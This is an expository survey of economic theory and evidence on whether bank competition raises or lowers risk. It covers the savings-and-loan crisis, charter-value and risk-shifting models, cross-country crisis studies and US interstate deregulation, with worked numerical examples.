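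Gambling for resurrection fits the order of events best, because most of the risk-taking came after interest rates had wiped out the industry's capital. Thrifts' franchise value had fallen earlier. Demsetz and colleagues date the fall to the 1970s, when money market funds drew away savers and a growing market in mortgage securities made home lending less profitable. But the law still kept most thrifts out of property development in the 1970s, so their not gambling on it then is no evidence that they were unwilling to.

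New thrifts had no old losses to recover. Under the lenient rules for young thrifts, someone could start one with $2 million of capital and have $1.3 billion of assets by the end of the first year. If those assets fell in value by 1 percent, the thrift would lose $13 million, more than six times what the owner had put in. Such an owner was solvent at the start but had almost no capital or franchise value to lose. The hypothesis implies that such an owner would gamble, though not because competition had eroded an established franchise.

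Mutual savings banks suffered losses similar to those of the thrifts when interest rates rose, and also had to compete with money market funds, but the FDIC insured them. It had the money to close the failing ones, and it limited the growth of others while giving them time to recover. Some failed later, but the FDIC says this cost far less than the thrift failures. The FDIC was judging its own work, and the two kinds of lender differed in other ways. Still, if competition had been the main cause of the thrift crisis, savings banks should have fared much worse than they did.

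The explanations can also contribute to one another. Insolvent Texas thrifts bid up deposit rates so much that even sound banks and thrifts in the state had to pay an extra half a percentage point or more, known as the Texas premium. Higher deposit rates reduce franchise value, so insolvent thrifts that regulators failed to close were reducing the franchise value of solvent ones. The premium peaked in 1987. By the end of 1989, after regulators had closed or merged many of the highest bidders, the average Texas bank was paying only 0.08 percentage points more than banks elsewhere.

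### Which Texas thrifts gambled

Bad loans can lower a bank's share price and raise its risk, so a low q and high risk may occur together even if neither causes the other. Gan (2004), in *Banking market structure and financial stability*, avoids part of this problem by studying what Texas thrifts did when the property market collapsed, a shock that Gan attributes to oil prices and tax law. Gan tests whether competition affects franchise value and whether franchise value affects risk.

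Gan compared 259 thrifts in 1984, using earnings as a share of assets to represent franchise value. Thrifts with more rivals in the same town earned less. Going from one thrift in a town to two lowered earnings by an estimated 0.5 percent of assets, when the average urban thrift earned only 0.22 percent. The effect was somewhat larger among urban thrifts alone and not statistically significant among rural ones. Across the full sample, the number of rivals and the other factors Gan included together explained only about 5 percent of the differences in earnings.

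The second test relies on a result from Suarez and others that a bank may go to either extreme of risk. Once the crash had wiped out current profits, a thrift with good prospects had a reason to play safe until times improved, while one with poor prospects had a reason to gamble. Risk should therefore have varied more across thrifts, and the link between low franchise value and high risk should have grown stronger. Gan measured the change in this link between 1984 and 1987, so an error in measuring franchise value would cancel out if it was about the same size in both years.

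The two measures of risk were direct investment in property and brokered deposits, which brokers collect from savers across the country and place in large bundles with institutions that pay high interest rates. At the average urban thrift, direct property investment rose from 1.0 to 2.7 percent of assets, and brokered deposits from 4.4 to 8.7 percent. But the 1987 medians for urban thrifts were only 0.5 and 1.9 percent, so a minority of thrifts accounted for most of the increase. The property figures understate the exposure, because a thrift might put $1,000 into a partnership with a developer and then lend the partnership far more. Gan found that thrifts with low franchise value were more likely to increase their risk, and that this link became stronger after the shock.

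This is better evidence than a simple correlation. Franchise value seems to have affected which troubled thrifts gambled for resurrection, so the two explanations partly overlap. Gan's second test provides less evidence for Keeley's claim that a gradual loss of market power makes solvent banks take more risk. Texas law also gave thrifts unusual freedom to choose their investments, so a similar loss of profits might have had much less effect where supervisors were stricter.

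### When the charter's value is partly the insurance

Share prices are also a flawed measure of franchise value because they include the value of deposit insurance to shareholders. Thomson, in *FSLIC Forbearances to Stockholders and the Value of Savings and Loan Shares*, gives the example of Beverly Hills Savings and Loan in California. At the end of March 1985 its debts exceeded its assets by $58.1 million on its books, but its shares were worth $19.2 million. The Bank Board stepped in within a month. Investors had apparently been paying for the chance that regulators would leave the thrift open long enough for it to recover. Thomson doubts that they knew of hidden gains, since the shortfall had grown to $540 million by June 1986 even though falling interest rates should have raised the value of its mortgages.

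Thomson then studied 43 thrifts from early 1984 to the middle of 1986, treating the part of each share price that book capital could not explain as charter value. This part made up 10 to 35 percent of the price, depending on the quarter. The share tended to be larger when investors put less value on a dollar of book capital, which they valued at between 40 and 82 cents. Because a genuine franchise should be worth more when a thrift is healthy, while deposit insurance is worth more when it is weak, Thomson concluded that much of the measured charter value came from insurance and regulators' leniency. The estimates are imprecise, and in five of the ten quarters the charter value was not statistically different from zero. The sample included only publicly traded thrifts, which were much larger than the average thrift.

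This matters for Keeley's test because q includes the value of the insurance as well as the franchise. Suppose two banks each have a q of 1.04. One has a franchise worth 4% of its assets and hardly benefits from the insurance, while the other has no franchise and an insurance guarantee worth 4% of its assets because it is taking large risks. Judged by q alone, they look equally well protected. This kind of error makes it harder to find that high-q banks are safer, so Keeley's results may understate the effect of franchise value. Bad loans bias the results in the opposite direction, because they lower q and raise risk together. Gan adds that the usual statistical remedy, replacing q with a related variable that is free of the error, does not work well here, because banks with more franchise value generally have less insurance value.

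### Tests on later data

Demsetz and colleagues followed 367 bank holding companies between 1991 and 1995. They measured risk by how much a company's share price moved from week to week, and franchise value by a measure close to Keeley's q. Companies with higher franchise value were less risky, even after allowing for how many shares the managers owned. Managers' shareholdings matter because Gorton and Rosen (1995) had blamed the risk-taking of the 1980s on managers rather than owners, arguing that managers of declining banks took risks to hide poor prospects from shareholders.

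Demsetz and colleagues found that managers' shareholdings affected risk only at banks with low franchise value. Where managers owned some shares, banks with low franchise value took about 50 percent more risk than banks with high franchise value. About 4 percent of the sample had low franchise value and managers who owned no shares, and these banks were safer than their shareholders would have liked. Most of them gave their managers shares within a year, and risk then rose. This fits the idea that owners want more risk when their bank has little franchise value to lose. But the measures of risk and franchise value both come from share prices, and Gan points out that shares tend to become more volatile when their price falls, so some of the link may result from how the two are measured. Demsetz and colleagues warn that their results come from a calm period and may not apply as strongly to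 the 1980s.

The link then seems to have weakened. Furlong and Kwan (2005), in *Market-to-Book, Charter Value, and Bank Risk-Taking*, studied American banking companies from 1986 to 2003. Charter value clearly restrained risk-taking in the earlier years, when it was low on average, but had a weaker effect later, after it had risen substantially. They argue that the fear of losing the charter mattered less by then because banks held more capital and regulation had made risk more expensive for them.

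Flannery and Rangan found that average capital at the 100 largest bank holding companies, measured at market prices, rose from 5.8 percent of assets in 1990 to 17.5 percent in 2001. Riskier companies began to hold more capital than safer ones only after about 1993. Flannery and Rangan attribute these changes mostly to laws of 1991 and 1993 that made uninsured creditors more likely to lose money in a bank failure, which led those creditors to charge for risk. If they are right, a bank could become more cautious without any change in its market power.

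Furlong and Kwan also found that charter value in these later years came mainly from size and efficiency. The ten largest companies held 35.4 percent of the industry's assets in 1992 and 60.6 percent in 2004, but concentration rose much less in the local markets where most customers bank. Some of the extra value may have come from the expectation that the government would rescue a very large bank. By Suarez's reasoning, value from that source would not restrain risk.

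## How cheaper loans can make banks safer

In most of the models so far, banks choose their own risks, and competition makes them reckless by raising what they pay depositors. But banks also compete for borrowers, which lowers loan rates. In *The Theory of Bank Risk Taking and Competition Revisited*, Boyd and de Nicoló (2005) argue that lower loan rates make banks safer because borrowers who owe less interest choose safer projects. They call the earlier theory fragile because it leaves this out. In the working-paper version, *Bank Risk-Taking and Competition Revisited* (De Nicolo and Boyd, 2003), they complain that the theory had led regulators to encourage mergers in response to banking trouble.

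*Bank Competition, Risk, and Asset Allocations* (Boyd, De Nicolò and Jalal, 2007) describes making only one change to Allen and Gale's standard model of banks competing for deposits, which was to add competition for loans along lines that Stiglitz and Weiss had set out in 1981. This reversed the model's prediction, so that more banks meant fewer failures.

### Why a higher loan rate makes borrowers gamble

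Suppose a borrower with no money of his own needs 100 for a project. He can choose any probability of success, p, but safer projects earn less when they succeed. A successful project earns 100 × (1 − p/2), which is 52 if its chance of success was 96 percent and 65 if it was 70 percent. If the project fails, the bank takes whatever is left and the borrower gets nothing. At a loan rate of r, his expected profit per 1 borrowed is p × (1 − p/2 − r), which is highest when p = 1 − r.

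At a loan rate of 4 percent, the safer project gives him 0.96 × (52 − 4) = 46.1 on average and the riskier one 0.70 × (65 − 4) = 42.7, so he picks the safer one. At 30 percent, the safer project gives him 0.96 × 22 = 21.1 and the riskier one 0.70 × 35 = 24.5, so he switches. He pays interest only if the project succeeds, so the higher rate costs him about 25 on average with the safer project but only 18 with the riskier one.

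Higher loan rates tempt borrowers to gamble for the same reason that higher deposit rates tempt banks to. This is the risk-shifting effect. The bank cannot forbid risky projects, because it sees whether a project succeeded but not how risky it was. If a few banks control the market and charge high rates, they will therefore have more defaults.

The example assumes that every extra point of interest adds a point to the default rate, which exaggerates how strongly borrowers respond to higher rates. Real borrowers usually have some of their own money at stake and may have few projects to choose from.

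### Loans that all fail together

Boyd and de Nicoló assume that all borrowers have the same kind of project and that the projects succeed or fail together, so the bank fails whenever its borrowers do. In the example, cutting the loan rate from 30 percent to 12 percent lowers the bank's chance of failure from 30 percent to 12 percent, and cutting the rate to 4 percent lowers the chance of failure to 4 percent.

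Under this assumption, the size of the bank's profit margin doesn't affect whether it can pay its depositors. Either every borrower repays, and even a thin margin is enough, or none does, and the bank collects no margin.

Boyd and colleagues later let banks hold riskless government bonds as well as loans. They found that adding banks still reduced the risk of failure, provided there were already enough of them. With very few banks, though, there may be no lending at all. A bank with so much market power would charge a rate that could push borrowers into projects so risky that lending would endanger its profit on cheap deposits. It would rather put everything into bonds, even though borrowers are willing to pay the rate. Such a bank cannot fail, so in this version of the model the most concentrated markets can also be the safest, but firms in them get no credit.

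### The interest that pays for defaults

Real loans rarely all fail at once. When some borrowers default, the interest from the others can cover the losses. Martinez-Miera and Repullo (2010), in *Does competition reduce the risk of bank failure?*, add this to the model. In their version, competition makes borrowers safer but also reduces the interest that the bank collects from those who repay. This reduction, called the margin effect, leaves the bank with less to cover its losses.

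Suppose the bank has no capital and has lent out 100 of deposits, on which it pays 2 percent interest. It charges an interest rate r on its loans and recovers half of each loan that defaults. If a share d of its loans default, it earns (1 − d) × r − 0.5 × d per unit lent. It fails if this is less than 0.02, which happens when d exceeds (r − 0.02) ÷ (r + 0.5).

At a loan rate of 4 percent, the bank can survive defaults of up to 3.7 percent, which is less than the 4 percent it should expect. At 12 percent, it can survive defaults of up to 16.1 percent, about a third more than the 12 percent expected. At 30 percent, it can survive defaults of up to 35 percent, only about a sixth more than the 30 percent expected. Of the three rates, 12 percent gives the bank the largest cushion relative to expected defaults.

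How often the bank fails also depends on how closely its borrowers' fortunes are linked. The table compares three cases, each with a very large number of loans. In the middle case, a fifth of the variation in borrowers' fortunes comes from the state of the economy and the rest from each borrower's own luck.

| Loan rate | Expected defaults | Defaults the bank can survive | Chance of failure if all loans fail together | Chance of failure if a fifth of the variation is shared | Chance of failure if loans are independent |
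|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 30% | 35.0% | 30% | 34% | 0% |
| 12% | 12% | 16.1% | 12% | 26% | 0% |
| 4% | 4% | 3.7% | 4% | 37% | 100% |

The middle case uses the same bell-curve model of linked defaults as Martinez-Miera and Repullo. With Φ for the standard normal distribution function and Φ⁻¹ for its inverse, the formula is:

chance of failure = Φ([Φ⁻¹(expected defaults) − √0.8 × Φ⁻¹(defaults the bank can survive)] ÷ √0.2)

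The chances of failure are high because the bank has no capital, but they follow the U shape that Martinez-Miera and Repullo found. Failure becomes less likely as more banks compete and the loan rate falls from 30 percent to 12, because borrowers become much safer. It becomes more likely again as further competition lowers the rate to 4 percent, because so little interest is left to cover defaults. At 4 percent the loans bring in only 1.84 on average, less than the 2 the bank owes its depositors. The bank can still gain from making them, because it keeps the surplus in good years while the deposit insurer pays for the bad ones. If the loans were independent, there would be no good years, and no bank would lend at that rate.

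Martinez-Miera and Repullo prove that the margin effect always dominates in their model once there are enough banks. As the loan rate approaches the 2 percent that the bank pays depositors, the share of defaults the bank can survive falls almost to zero, while about 2 percent of borrowers still default. Their simulations also show that the more closely loans are linked, the more banks a market can have before adding more makes failure more likely. In the example, failure is least likely at a loan rate between 11 and 12 percent when a fifth of the variation is shared, and between 6 and 7 percent when half is shared.

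### Borrowers who are not all alike

Even if competition helps at high loan rates, banks may never charge rates that high. *Competition and the risk of bank failure* (Dos Santos Ferreira and Modesto, 2021) makes this objection with a model in which each borrower has one fixed project and cannot make it riskier. The projects all have the same expected gain, so the safer ones earn less when they succeed. Suppose that one project has a 90 percent chance of earning 6.7 percent and another has a 60 percent chance of earning 10 percent. Both owners will borrow at a loan rate of 6 percent, but only the owner of the riskier project will borrow at 8 percent. Higher loan rates therefore still make the bank's loans riskier, but they do so by driving away safer borrowers, which economists call adverse selection.

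In this model, too, failure becomes less likely and then more likely as the loan rate rises. With their illustrative deposit rate of 2 percent and loss of 20 percent on each defaulted loan, and assuming a single shock drives all defaults, their formulas put the safest loan rate at about 8.6 percent. A monopolist would charge about 12.4 percent, but two competing banks would charge only about 5.3 percent, and further competition would lower the rate and make failure more likely. The monopolist is also slightly safer than either of the two competitors, so competition never makes banks safer in this case.

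They trace the disagreement with Boyd and de Nicoló to the assumption that all borrowers are identical. If one shock hits identical projects, either all of them survive or none does, so the bank's margin cannot affect whether it fails. If the projects differ, a moderate shock ruins only the riskiest, and the interest from the others helps to keep the bank solvent. Boyd and de Nicoló's result therefore requires both a common shock and borrowers so similar that the shock ruins all of them or none.

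They prove their own result only for evenly spread risks, and the borrowers in their model never respond to higher rates by taking more risk. Still, the question of which rates banks would actually charge applies to the worked example. A bank that bore all its losses would never charge more than 25 percent in the example, because above that rate the extra defaults would cost it more than the extra interest brought in. A bank that can leave losses to the insurer might charge more. Competition could still make the bank safer by lowering the rate from 25 percent to about 12, but the example does not show how many banks that would take.

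### Banks that respond to safer borrowers

Boyd and de Nicoló's banks also have little choice over whom they lend to. Freixas and Ma (2014), in *Banking Competition and Stability*, discuss a reply by Wagner in which both the bank and its borrower choose how much risk to take. The bank first chooses what type of borrower to finance, knowing how each type will behave at a given loan rate. Competition lets borrowers switch to a rival more easily, which forces the bank to charge less.

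Suppose the bank can lend 100 to one of two borrowers, using insured deposits that cost 2 percent. The bank has no capital, so it loses nothing when a loan defaults. It would charge the first borrower 12 percent and expect repayment 90 percent of the time, for an average profit of 0.90 × 10 = 9.0. It would charge the second borrower 13 percent and expect repayment 80 percent of the time, for an average profit of 0.80 × 11 = 8.8. It therefore prefers the first borrower.

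Now competition cuts both rates by 4 points, and both borrowers become 4 points more likely to repay. The first borrower is now worth 0.94 × 6 = 5.6 to the bank, and the second is worth 0.84 × 7 = 5.9. The bank switches to the second borrower, so its chance of a default rises from 10 percent to 16 percent even though both borrowers have become safer. The riskier borrower still pays one point more in interest, but the bank now loses less profit in a default. This is the reasoning behind the no-gambling condition, applied to the profit on a single loan.

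In Wagner's model, the bank always more than offsets the greater safety of its borrowers, so competition makes it riskier. This result depends on the strong assumptions that the bank makes only one loan and can tell exactly how risky each type of borrower will be. A bank that found it hard to tell borrowers apart could not offset their greater safety so precisely, though it could still ask for less collateral or spend less on checking loans.

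A bank can also respond by changing how much it borrows, but Freixas and Ma first hold its debt fixed. They find that competition then lowers the bank's risk of insolvency only if r² is greater than x × debt, where r is what a borrower repays per 1 borrowed, x is what a successful project pays, and debt is what the bank owes per 1 it has lent. If x is 1.25 and the debt is 0.9, competition makes the bank safer as long as the loan rate is above about 6.1 percent. If x is 1.35 with the same debt, the rate has to be above about 10.2 percent. Borrowers with very profitable projects have plenty to lose whatever the loan rate, so a lower rate does little to make them more careful, and the margin effect is more likely to outweigh this benefit. Freixas and Ma suggest that competition is therefore more dangerous in a boom than in a slump.

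They then let the bank choose how much to borrow from uninsured professional lenders, who can withdraw early. The condition now counts only insured deposits as debt. When the loan rate falls, the bank promises less to these lenders, which protects some of its cushion, but it still owes insured depositors the full amount. With x at 1.25 and insured deposits of 0.6, competition makes the bank less likely to become insolvent at any loan rate. With insured deposits of 0.9, it does so only when the loan rate is above 6.1 percent. Competition is therefore most likely to harm banks that rely on insured deposits and already have thin margins.

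A solvent bank can still fail if its lenders panic and withdraw their money. Freixas and Ma find that when banks choose their own debt, the risk of such a run always moves in the opposite direction to the risk of insolvency, and the effect on insolvency is larger. De Nicoló and Lucchetta's *Financial Intermediation, Competition, and Risk* (2009) uses a model of the whole economy and finds that more bank competition lowers economy-wide risk but also lowers banks' capital ratios. A bank's loans may thus become safer while its owners put up less of their own money.

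### When new rivals bring new customers

All of these arguments assume that competition lowers loan rates. Dam and Sengupta (2020), in *Bank Competition and Risk-Taking under Market Integration*, point out that much of the growth in bank competition came from laws that opened separate regional markets to one another. Joining two regions gives each bank more rivals, but also more depositors and borrowers. If the merged market gains many borrowers and few depositors, demand for loans grows more than deposits do, and loan rates may rise despite the added competition.

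In their basic model, as in Boyd and de Nicoló's, all loans fail together. If higher rates make borrowers gamble, adding rivals within one region reduces risk. Merging regions increases risk only when the regions differ in size and the demand for loans grows enough to outweigh the effect of the extra rivals. If loans in different regions fail at different times, a merged bank can spread its risks more cheaply and charge less, so demand has to grow even more for merging regions to increase risk.

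They also question whether higher loan rates always make borrowers take more risk. If a project has diminishing returns, a higher rate can lead borrowers to take more risk or less, depending on how quickly the returns diminish. Reforms that let banks expand into new territory, such as the branching laws Keeley studied, may therefore raise or lower risk, even where they clearly bring in new rivals.

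### Who chooses the risk and who bears it

Boyd, De Nicolò and Al Jalal (2006), in *Bank Risk Taking and Competition Revisited*, compare a model based on charter value with their own, letting banks hold bonds in both. In the charter-value model, more banks normally mean more risk, while in theirs more banks mean less. They explain the difference by distinguishing bonds from loans. A bank can't change a bond's risk and decides only how much to buy, but the terms it sets on a loan change what the borrower does with the money.

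Most banks make both kinds of decision, often in the same transaction. A thrift that bought land in Texas chose the risk itself, while one that lent to a developer chose the developer but not what the developer built, which the interest rate may have affected. The more of the risk borrowers choose, the stronger the case that cheaper loans will make a bank safer, and the weaker the case that thinner margins will make it reckless.

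Whether cheaper loans make a bank safer also depends on how likely its borrowers are to default together. If they all depend on one local industry, they may all stop paying interest in a bad year, so the bank loses little safety when competition lowers its interest income and gains a lot when its borrowers become safer. A bank with thousands of unrelated borrowers expects some defaults every year and covers the losses with interest from the others. Competition can ruin such a bank by reducing that interest, even if every borrower has become more careful.

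## What the evidence across countries and banks shows

Economists have compared countries and banks that face more competition with those that face less, because theory alone cannot settle whether competition makes banks safer. Their results conflict, partly because they measure competition in different ways.

### Crises and the share of the largest banks

Beck, Demirguc-Kunt and Levine (2005), in *Bank Concentration and Fragility*, studied 69 countries from 1980 to 1997 and identified 47 banking crises. They counted banking trouble as a systemic crisis if the government took emergency measures such as freezing deposits or nationalised banks on a large scale, if bad assets reached 10 percent of all bank assets, or if the rescue cost at least 2 percent of a year's national output. They measured concentration as the share of bank assets held by the three largest banks, which averaged 72 percent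 and ranged from 19 percent in the United States to 100 percent in several African countries.

Crises were less likely in the more concentrated systems, even after the economists allowed for growth, inflation, interest rates, exchange rates, the generosity of deposit insurance and other factors. Their unadjusted country figures show a similar but modest pattern. At least one crisis occurred in 16 of the 22 countries (73 percent) where the three largest banks held less than 60 percent of assets, and in 25 of the other 47 (53 percent). But the average share of the three largest banks was 70 percent in countries that had a crisis and 74 percent in countries that did not, so concentration alone would be a poor predictor of crises.

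The concentration figures are averages for 1988 to 1997, but 17 of the 47 crises began before 1988. A crisis can close weak banks or push them into mergers, and those mergers would make the crisis countries look more concentrated. That works against the finding, so it probably does not explain it. Beck and colleagues also got the same result using concentration in 1988, although this halved the number of observations.

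The link between concentration and stability fits the franchise-value hypothesis, but it may have another cause. If concentration prevented crises by protecting monopoly profits, rules that keep out new banks should prevent them too. Beck and colleagues tested this using a survey of bank regulators, which showed what share of applications to open a bank the authorities rejected and how tightly they restricted what banks could do. Countries whose rules made competition easier had fewer crises. Adding the rules to the analysis did not weaken the link between concentration and stability, so the economists concluded that concentration reflects something other than a lack of competition. They suggest that concentrated systems tend to have larger banks that spread their risks better.

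The survey dates from 1999, after the crises it is used to help explain. Beck and colleagues reply that countries rarely changed these rules after a crisis, and the few that did mostly loosened them. Loosening would make crisis countries look more open to competition than they were before the crisis, so these changes cannot explain why open countries appear safer.

### How banks behave when costs rise

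Schaeck, Cihak and Wolfe, in *Are competitive banking systems more stable?*, tried to measure competition more directly, using the H-statistic that Panzar and Rosse devised in 1987. It measures how much a bank's revenue changes when its costs change. Suppose wages, deposit rates and all other costs rise by 10 percent. In a perfectly competitive market, prices eventually rise by 10 percent, some banks leave, and each survivor's revenue ends up 10 percent higher, so H is 1. A monopolist also raises its price, but it loses so many customers that its revenue falls, so H is negative. If demand falls by about 2 percent for each 1 percent increase in price, the monopolist's revenue falls by about 9 percent. Researchers usually read values between 0 and 1 as degrees of competition.

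Across 45 countries, Schaeck and colleagues found that banking systems with a higher H, which indicates more competition, had fewer crises and went longer before having one. This held after they controlled for concentration, which was associated with more crises and an earlier first one.

Their result on competition agrees with that of Beck and colleagues, since both found fewer crises where banks had to compete. A system can be both concentrated and competitive, as the two national banks with a branch in every town showed. A country with a few large banks that spread their risks and compete hard could be stable for both reasons. But the two groups found opposite effects of concentration, and the difference between concentration and market power does not explain why. They used different countries, years and control variables, any of which could be responsible.

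The H-statistic also has critics. De Nicolo, Boyd and Al Jalal object that a higher value does not always mean more competition. Studies that compare it with concentration give conflicting results. Bikker and Haaf found less competition in the more concentrated of 23 industrialised countries, while Claessens and Laeven found, across 50 countries, that concentration went with more competition or was unrelated to it. *Are More Competitive Banking Systems More Stable?*, an earlier version of the crisis study with 38 countries, uses H-statistics from 1994 to 2001, in some cases measured after the crisis, and draws no conclusions about cause and effect.

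Bandaranayake, Das and Reed (2020), in *Are Competitive Banking Systems Really More Stable?*, reproduced this finding exactly with the original data. When they used the data providers' revised figures, keeping the same variables, method and sample, the estimated effect of H on crises was small and no longer statistically significant. Extending the period to 2011 gave the same result. In an earlier version, Das, Bandarnayake and Reed (2017), in *A Replication of “Are Competitive Banking Systems More Stable?”*, confirmed the result on concentration.

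The cross-country studies provide little evidence that competition causes crises and only weak evidence that it prevents them. They might miss a real effect in either direction, because they cover only a few dozen crises and the countries differ in many other ways.

### Comparing banks one by one

There are far more banks than countries, and the differences between two banks in the same country are easier to account for. Most banks never fail, however, so researchers need some other measure of how close each one is to failing. A common choice is the Z-score:

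Z = (equity ÷ assets + return on assets) ÷ standard deviation of return on assets

A bank with equity equal to 10 percent of its assets, an average return on assets of 1 percent a year and a standard deviation of 0.3 points in that return has a Z-score of (10 + 1) ÷ 0.3, or about 37. Its return would have to fall about 37 standard deviations below its average to wipe out its equity, so a higher score means a safer bank.

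Boyd, De Nicolo and Al Jalal used Z-scores to test whether cheaper loans make banks safer. Their first sample was about 2,500 small American banks in June 2003. Each operated in a single rural county, so the researchers knew which rivals it faced, which is rarely possible with large banks. They measured concentration by the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, the sum of the squared market shares, in percent, of a county's banks. Four equal banks give 4 × 25² = 2,500, and a monopoly gives 10,000. The counties had an average index of 2,856.

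Banks in more concentrated counties earned higher returns on their assets, as the franchise-value hypothesis predicts, and held about as much equity as other banks. But their Z-scores were lower because their earnings were more volatile. Less competition seems to have created rents in these counties, but the rents did not make the banks safer.

It is less clear how much weight this result deserves. The link between concentration and Z-scores was not significant in the simplest comparison, and became significant only after the researchers allowed for differences between counties and between banks. Hardly any of these banks was in danger, since the average Z-score was about 36 in what the researchers describe as a very profitable and stable period. A county with one bank is also often a small place that depends on one or two industries, which would make the bank's earnings volatile however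 many rivals it had. The researchers allowed for local incomes, farming, unemployment and labour force growth, but these may not capture all the relevant differences between counties.

Their second sample covered about 2,700 banks in 134 countries from 1993 to 2004, excluding the United States, Western Europe and Japan. Z-scores were again lower in more concentrated markets. But here, banks in concentrated markets had lower returns on assets and less equity as well as more volatile earnings. Total profit per bank was higher, but a bank that earns less on each unit of assets does not seem to have a valuable franchise to protect. The economists had to treat each country as a single market, so a country of local monopolies would count as competitive.

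*Bank Competition and Financial Stability* (Berger, Klapper and Turk-Ariss, 2009) gives the franchise-value hypothesis more support. It examined 8,235 banks in 23 developed countries and found that those with more market power had riskier loans but were less risky overall, partly because they held more equity. So Keeley may be right that market power makes banks safer, even if Boyd and de Nicoló are right that it makes their loans riskier. Arping warned that the two risks could diverge in this way.

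Jiménez, Lopez and Saurina (2013), in *How Does Competition Affect Bank Risk-Taking?*, studied banks in Spain, which all have the same regulator, and found that the results depended on how they measured competition. When they used concentration, they found a curved relationship between concentration and risk, of the kind Martinez-Miera and Repullo had predicted. When they used the Lerner index, a measure of market power, banks with more power over borrowers had fewer bad loans, but power over depositors made no clear difference.

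### When states opened their borders

All of these comparisons share a weakness. Corbae and Levine (2019), in *Competition, Stability, and Efficiency in the Banking Industry*, point out that stable markets may attract new banks, which would make competition look safe even if it is not. Better regulation might also both attract new banks and prevent failures. To avoid these problems, researchers look for cases in which something unrelated to the banks' prospects changed how much competition they faced.

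Jiang, Levine and Lin found such a case in the removal of barriers to banking between American states. For most of the twentieth century, each state kept out banks from other states. Starting in 1982, states let them in, most through deals with particular states and some by opening to banks from every state. A federal law removed most of the remaining limits in 1995. Earlier researchers had treated a state as open from the year of its first deal, but Jiang and colleagues recorded which states' banks could enter each state in each year.

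Corbae and Levine then used distance to estimate how much new competition each bank in a state faced. Distant branches cost more to run, so banks tend to expand near home. In their example, when Wyoming opens to banks from Montana, a bank in Sheridan, near the Montana border, faces more new competition than one in Cheyenne, far to the south. A recession or a change in state tax affects both banks, so comparing them in the same year helps separate the effect of competition from that of statewide changes.

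Corbae and Levine repeated the analysis with data on bank holding companies from 1987 to 1995. They estimate that an increase in competition from the 25th to the 75th percentile reduced a company's charter value by about 50 percent and made its share price 56 percent more volatile. They define charter value in two slightly different ways. The 50 percent makes sense as a fall in the value of the shares relative to the bank's assets. It can hardly be a fall in the market value of the assets themselves, which Keeley's q measures, because most of that value belongs to the bank's creditors and does not disappear when competition increases.

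The rise in share-price volatility may overstate the change in banks' behaviour, as Gan's point about share prices implies. Suppose a bank has loans worth 100, debts of 95 and a franchise worth 5, so its shares are worth 10. If the value of its loans moves by 0.1 on a typical day, its shares move by 1 percent. If competition then destroys the franchise, the shares are worth 5, and the same 0.1 moves them by 2 percent, although the bank has not changed its loans. Corbae and Levine allow for each bank's ratio of debt to equity in the previous year, which may remove only part of this effect. Jiang and colleagues offer better evidence that behaviour changed, having found that banks lent more to unprofitable firms and to firms close to default.

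Corbae and Levine also split the companies at the median size, controlling for the cost of their short-term borrowing. Competition was associated with higher risk among the larger companies, but among the smaller ones the estimate had the opposite sign and was not statistically different from zero. De Nicolo, Boyd and Al Jalal found that competition was associated with lower risk among small banks, so the two sets of results conflict less than they first appear to.

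Another difficulty is that most deals between states were reciprocal. When Montana's banks could enter Wyoming, the bank in Sheridan could usually expand into Montana. Some of the extra risk may therefore come from new opportunities rather than lost rents, as with the liberalisation in East Asia.

*The Effects of Banking Competition on Growth and Financial Stability* (Carlson, Correia and Luck, 2022) studies a case in which only the cost of entry changed. In the late nineteenth century, federal law required a new national bank to have at least $50,000 of capital in a town of up to 6,000 people and at least $100,000 in a larger one. When a census showed that a town had grown past 6,000, the higher requirement applied to new banks but not to existing ones. The paper compares towns on either side of this threshold. Where entry was cheaper, banks lent more, which helped the local economy, but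 they also took more risk and were more likely to fail.

This result adds to the interstate study because it concerns actual bank failures, which do not depend on share prices. It also comes from a time when the United States had no federal deposit insurance, so competition can make banks take more risk even when their depositors stand to lose money. A flat insurance premium makes the risk-taking worse but does not seem to be necessary for it.

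### An average close to zero

*Bank Competition and Financial Stability* (Zigraiova and Havránek, 2016) combines 598 estimates from 31 studies of how competition affects stability. Taken together, the estimates show almost no relationship. Researchers seem somewhat more likely to publish some results than others, but correcting for this does not change the conclusion. A study's results depend systematically on how it measures competition and stability.

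The average effect can be close to zero even if competition matters, because competition may make some banks safer and others riskier. Martinez-Miera and Repullo's model would produce this result in a sample containing both markets with few banks and markets with many. The average also gives a lot of weight to ordinary comparisons between banks or countries, in which cause and effect are hard to separate. Two studies with stronger designs, by Jiang and colleagues and by Carlson and colleagues, came out after the period that Zigraiova and Havránek covered, and both found that more competition meant more risk. But both concern the United States in periods when legal barriers had given many banks something close to a local monopoly, so they are weaker evidence about what happens when an already competitive market gains another bank.

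### What regulation can offset

Corbae and Levine argue that a country can have the benefits of competition without the extra risk if it limits how much banks borrow and makes managers care about the long run. In their data, banks with more debt were riskier, and those with large institutional shareholders were less risky. Corbae and Levine expect such shareholders to keep managers from chasing short-term gains, but do not claim to have shown that the shareholders caused the lower risk.

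In a model of competing banks with parameters set to resemble the American industry, a monopoly bank takes 27 percent less risk than each bank in a market of three, and total lending is 56 percent lower. The best outcome for society would be 9 percent less risk and 24 percent less lending than in the three-bank market. The monopolist is therefore too cautious, and a regulator who only tried to minimise failures would deprive borrowers of useful loans.

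In the model, banks take 6 percent more risk if the government will rescue a failing bank with a probability of 80 percent and leave its owners and managers most of its value. Higher profits then attract new banks, and the extra competition brings the increase in risk to 14 percent. A researcher who saw more banks and more risk together could wrongly attribute all of the added risk to competition, when the rescue policy caused both changes.

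The size of these effects depends on the model's assumptions. In the model, banks compete for deposits but not for borrowers, and all of a bank's loans succeed or fail together. It leaves out the possibility that competition makes borrowers safer, so its good fit with the American data is not evidence against Boyd and de Nicoló.

### The risk of one bank and the risk of the system

Most of these studies measure the risk of individual banks, but a banking crisis depends on how many banks fail at once and how large they are. Imagine a country with ten equal banks, each with a 5 percent chance of failing in a given year. If the failures are independent, the country will lose at least half of its banking system in about one year in 16,000. Now suppose mergers leave two equal banks, each safer than before, with a 4 percent chance of failing. The country will then lose at least half of its banking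 system in nearly 8 percent of years. If the original ten banks had all lent to the same property developers and so always failed together, the chance would have been 5 percent.

Bank-level studies can therefore find that concentration makes banks safer while cross-country studies find that it makes crises more likely. De Nicolò and colleagues (2004) studied the five largest banks in each of a number of countries from 1993 to 2000 and found that the risk of the five failing together was higher where banking was more concentrated. But Jiang and colleagues found that competition also increased how much each American bank added to the risk of the whole system. Opening a border to competing banks weakens many banks at the same time, perhaps through the same kinds of loans, while mergers make each failure larger. A country that merges its banks to protect their franchises reduces the first danger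 but increases the second.

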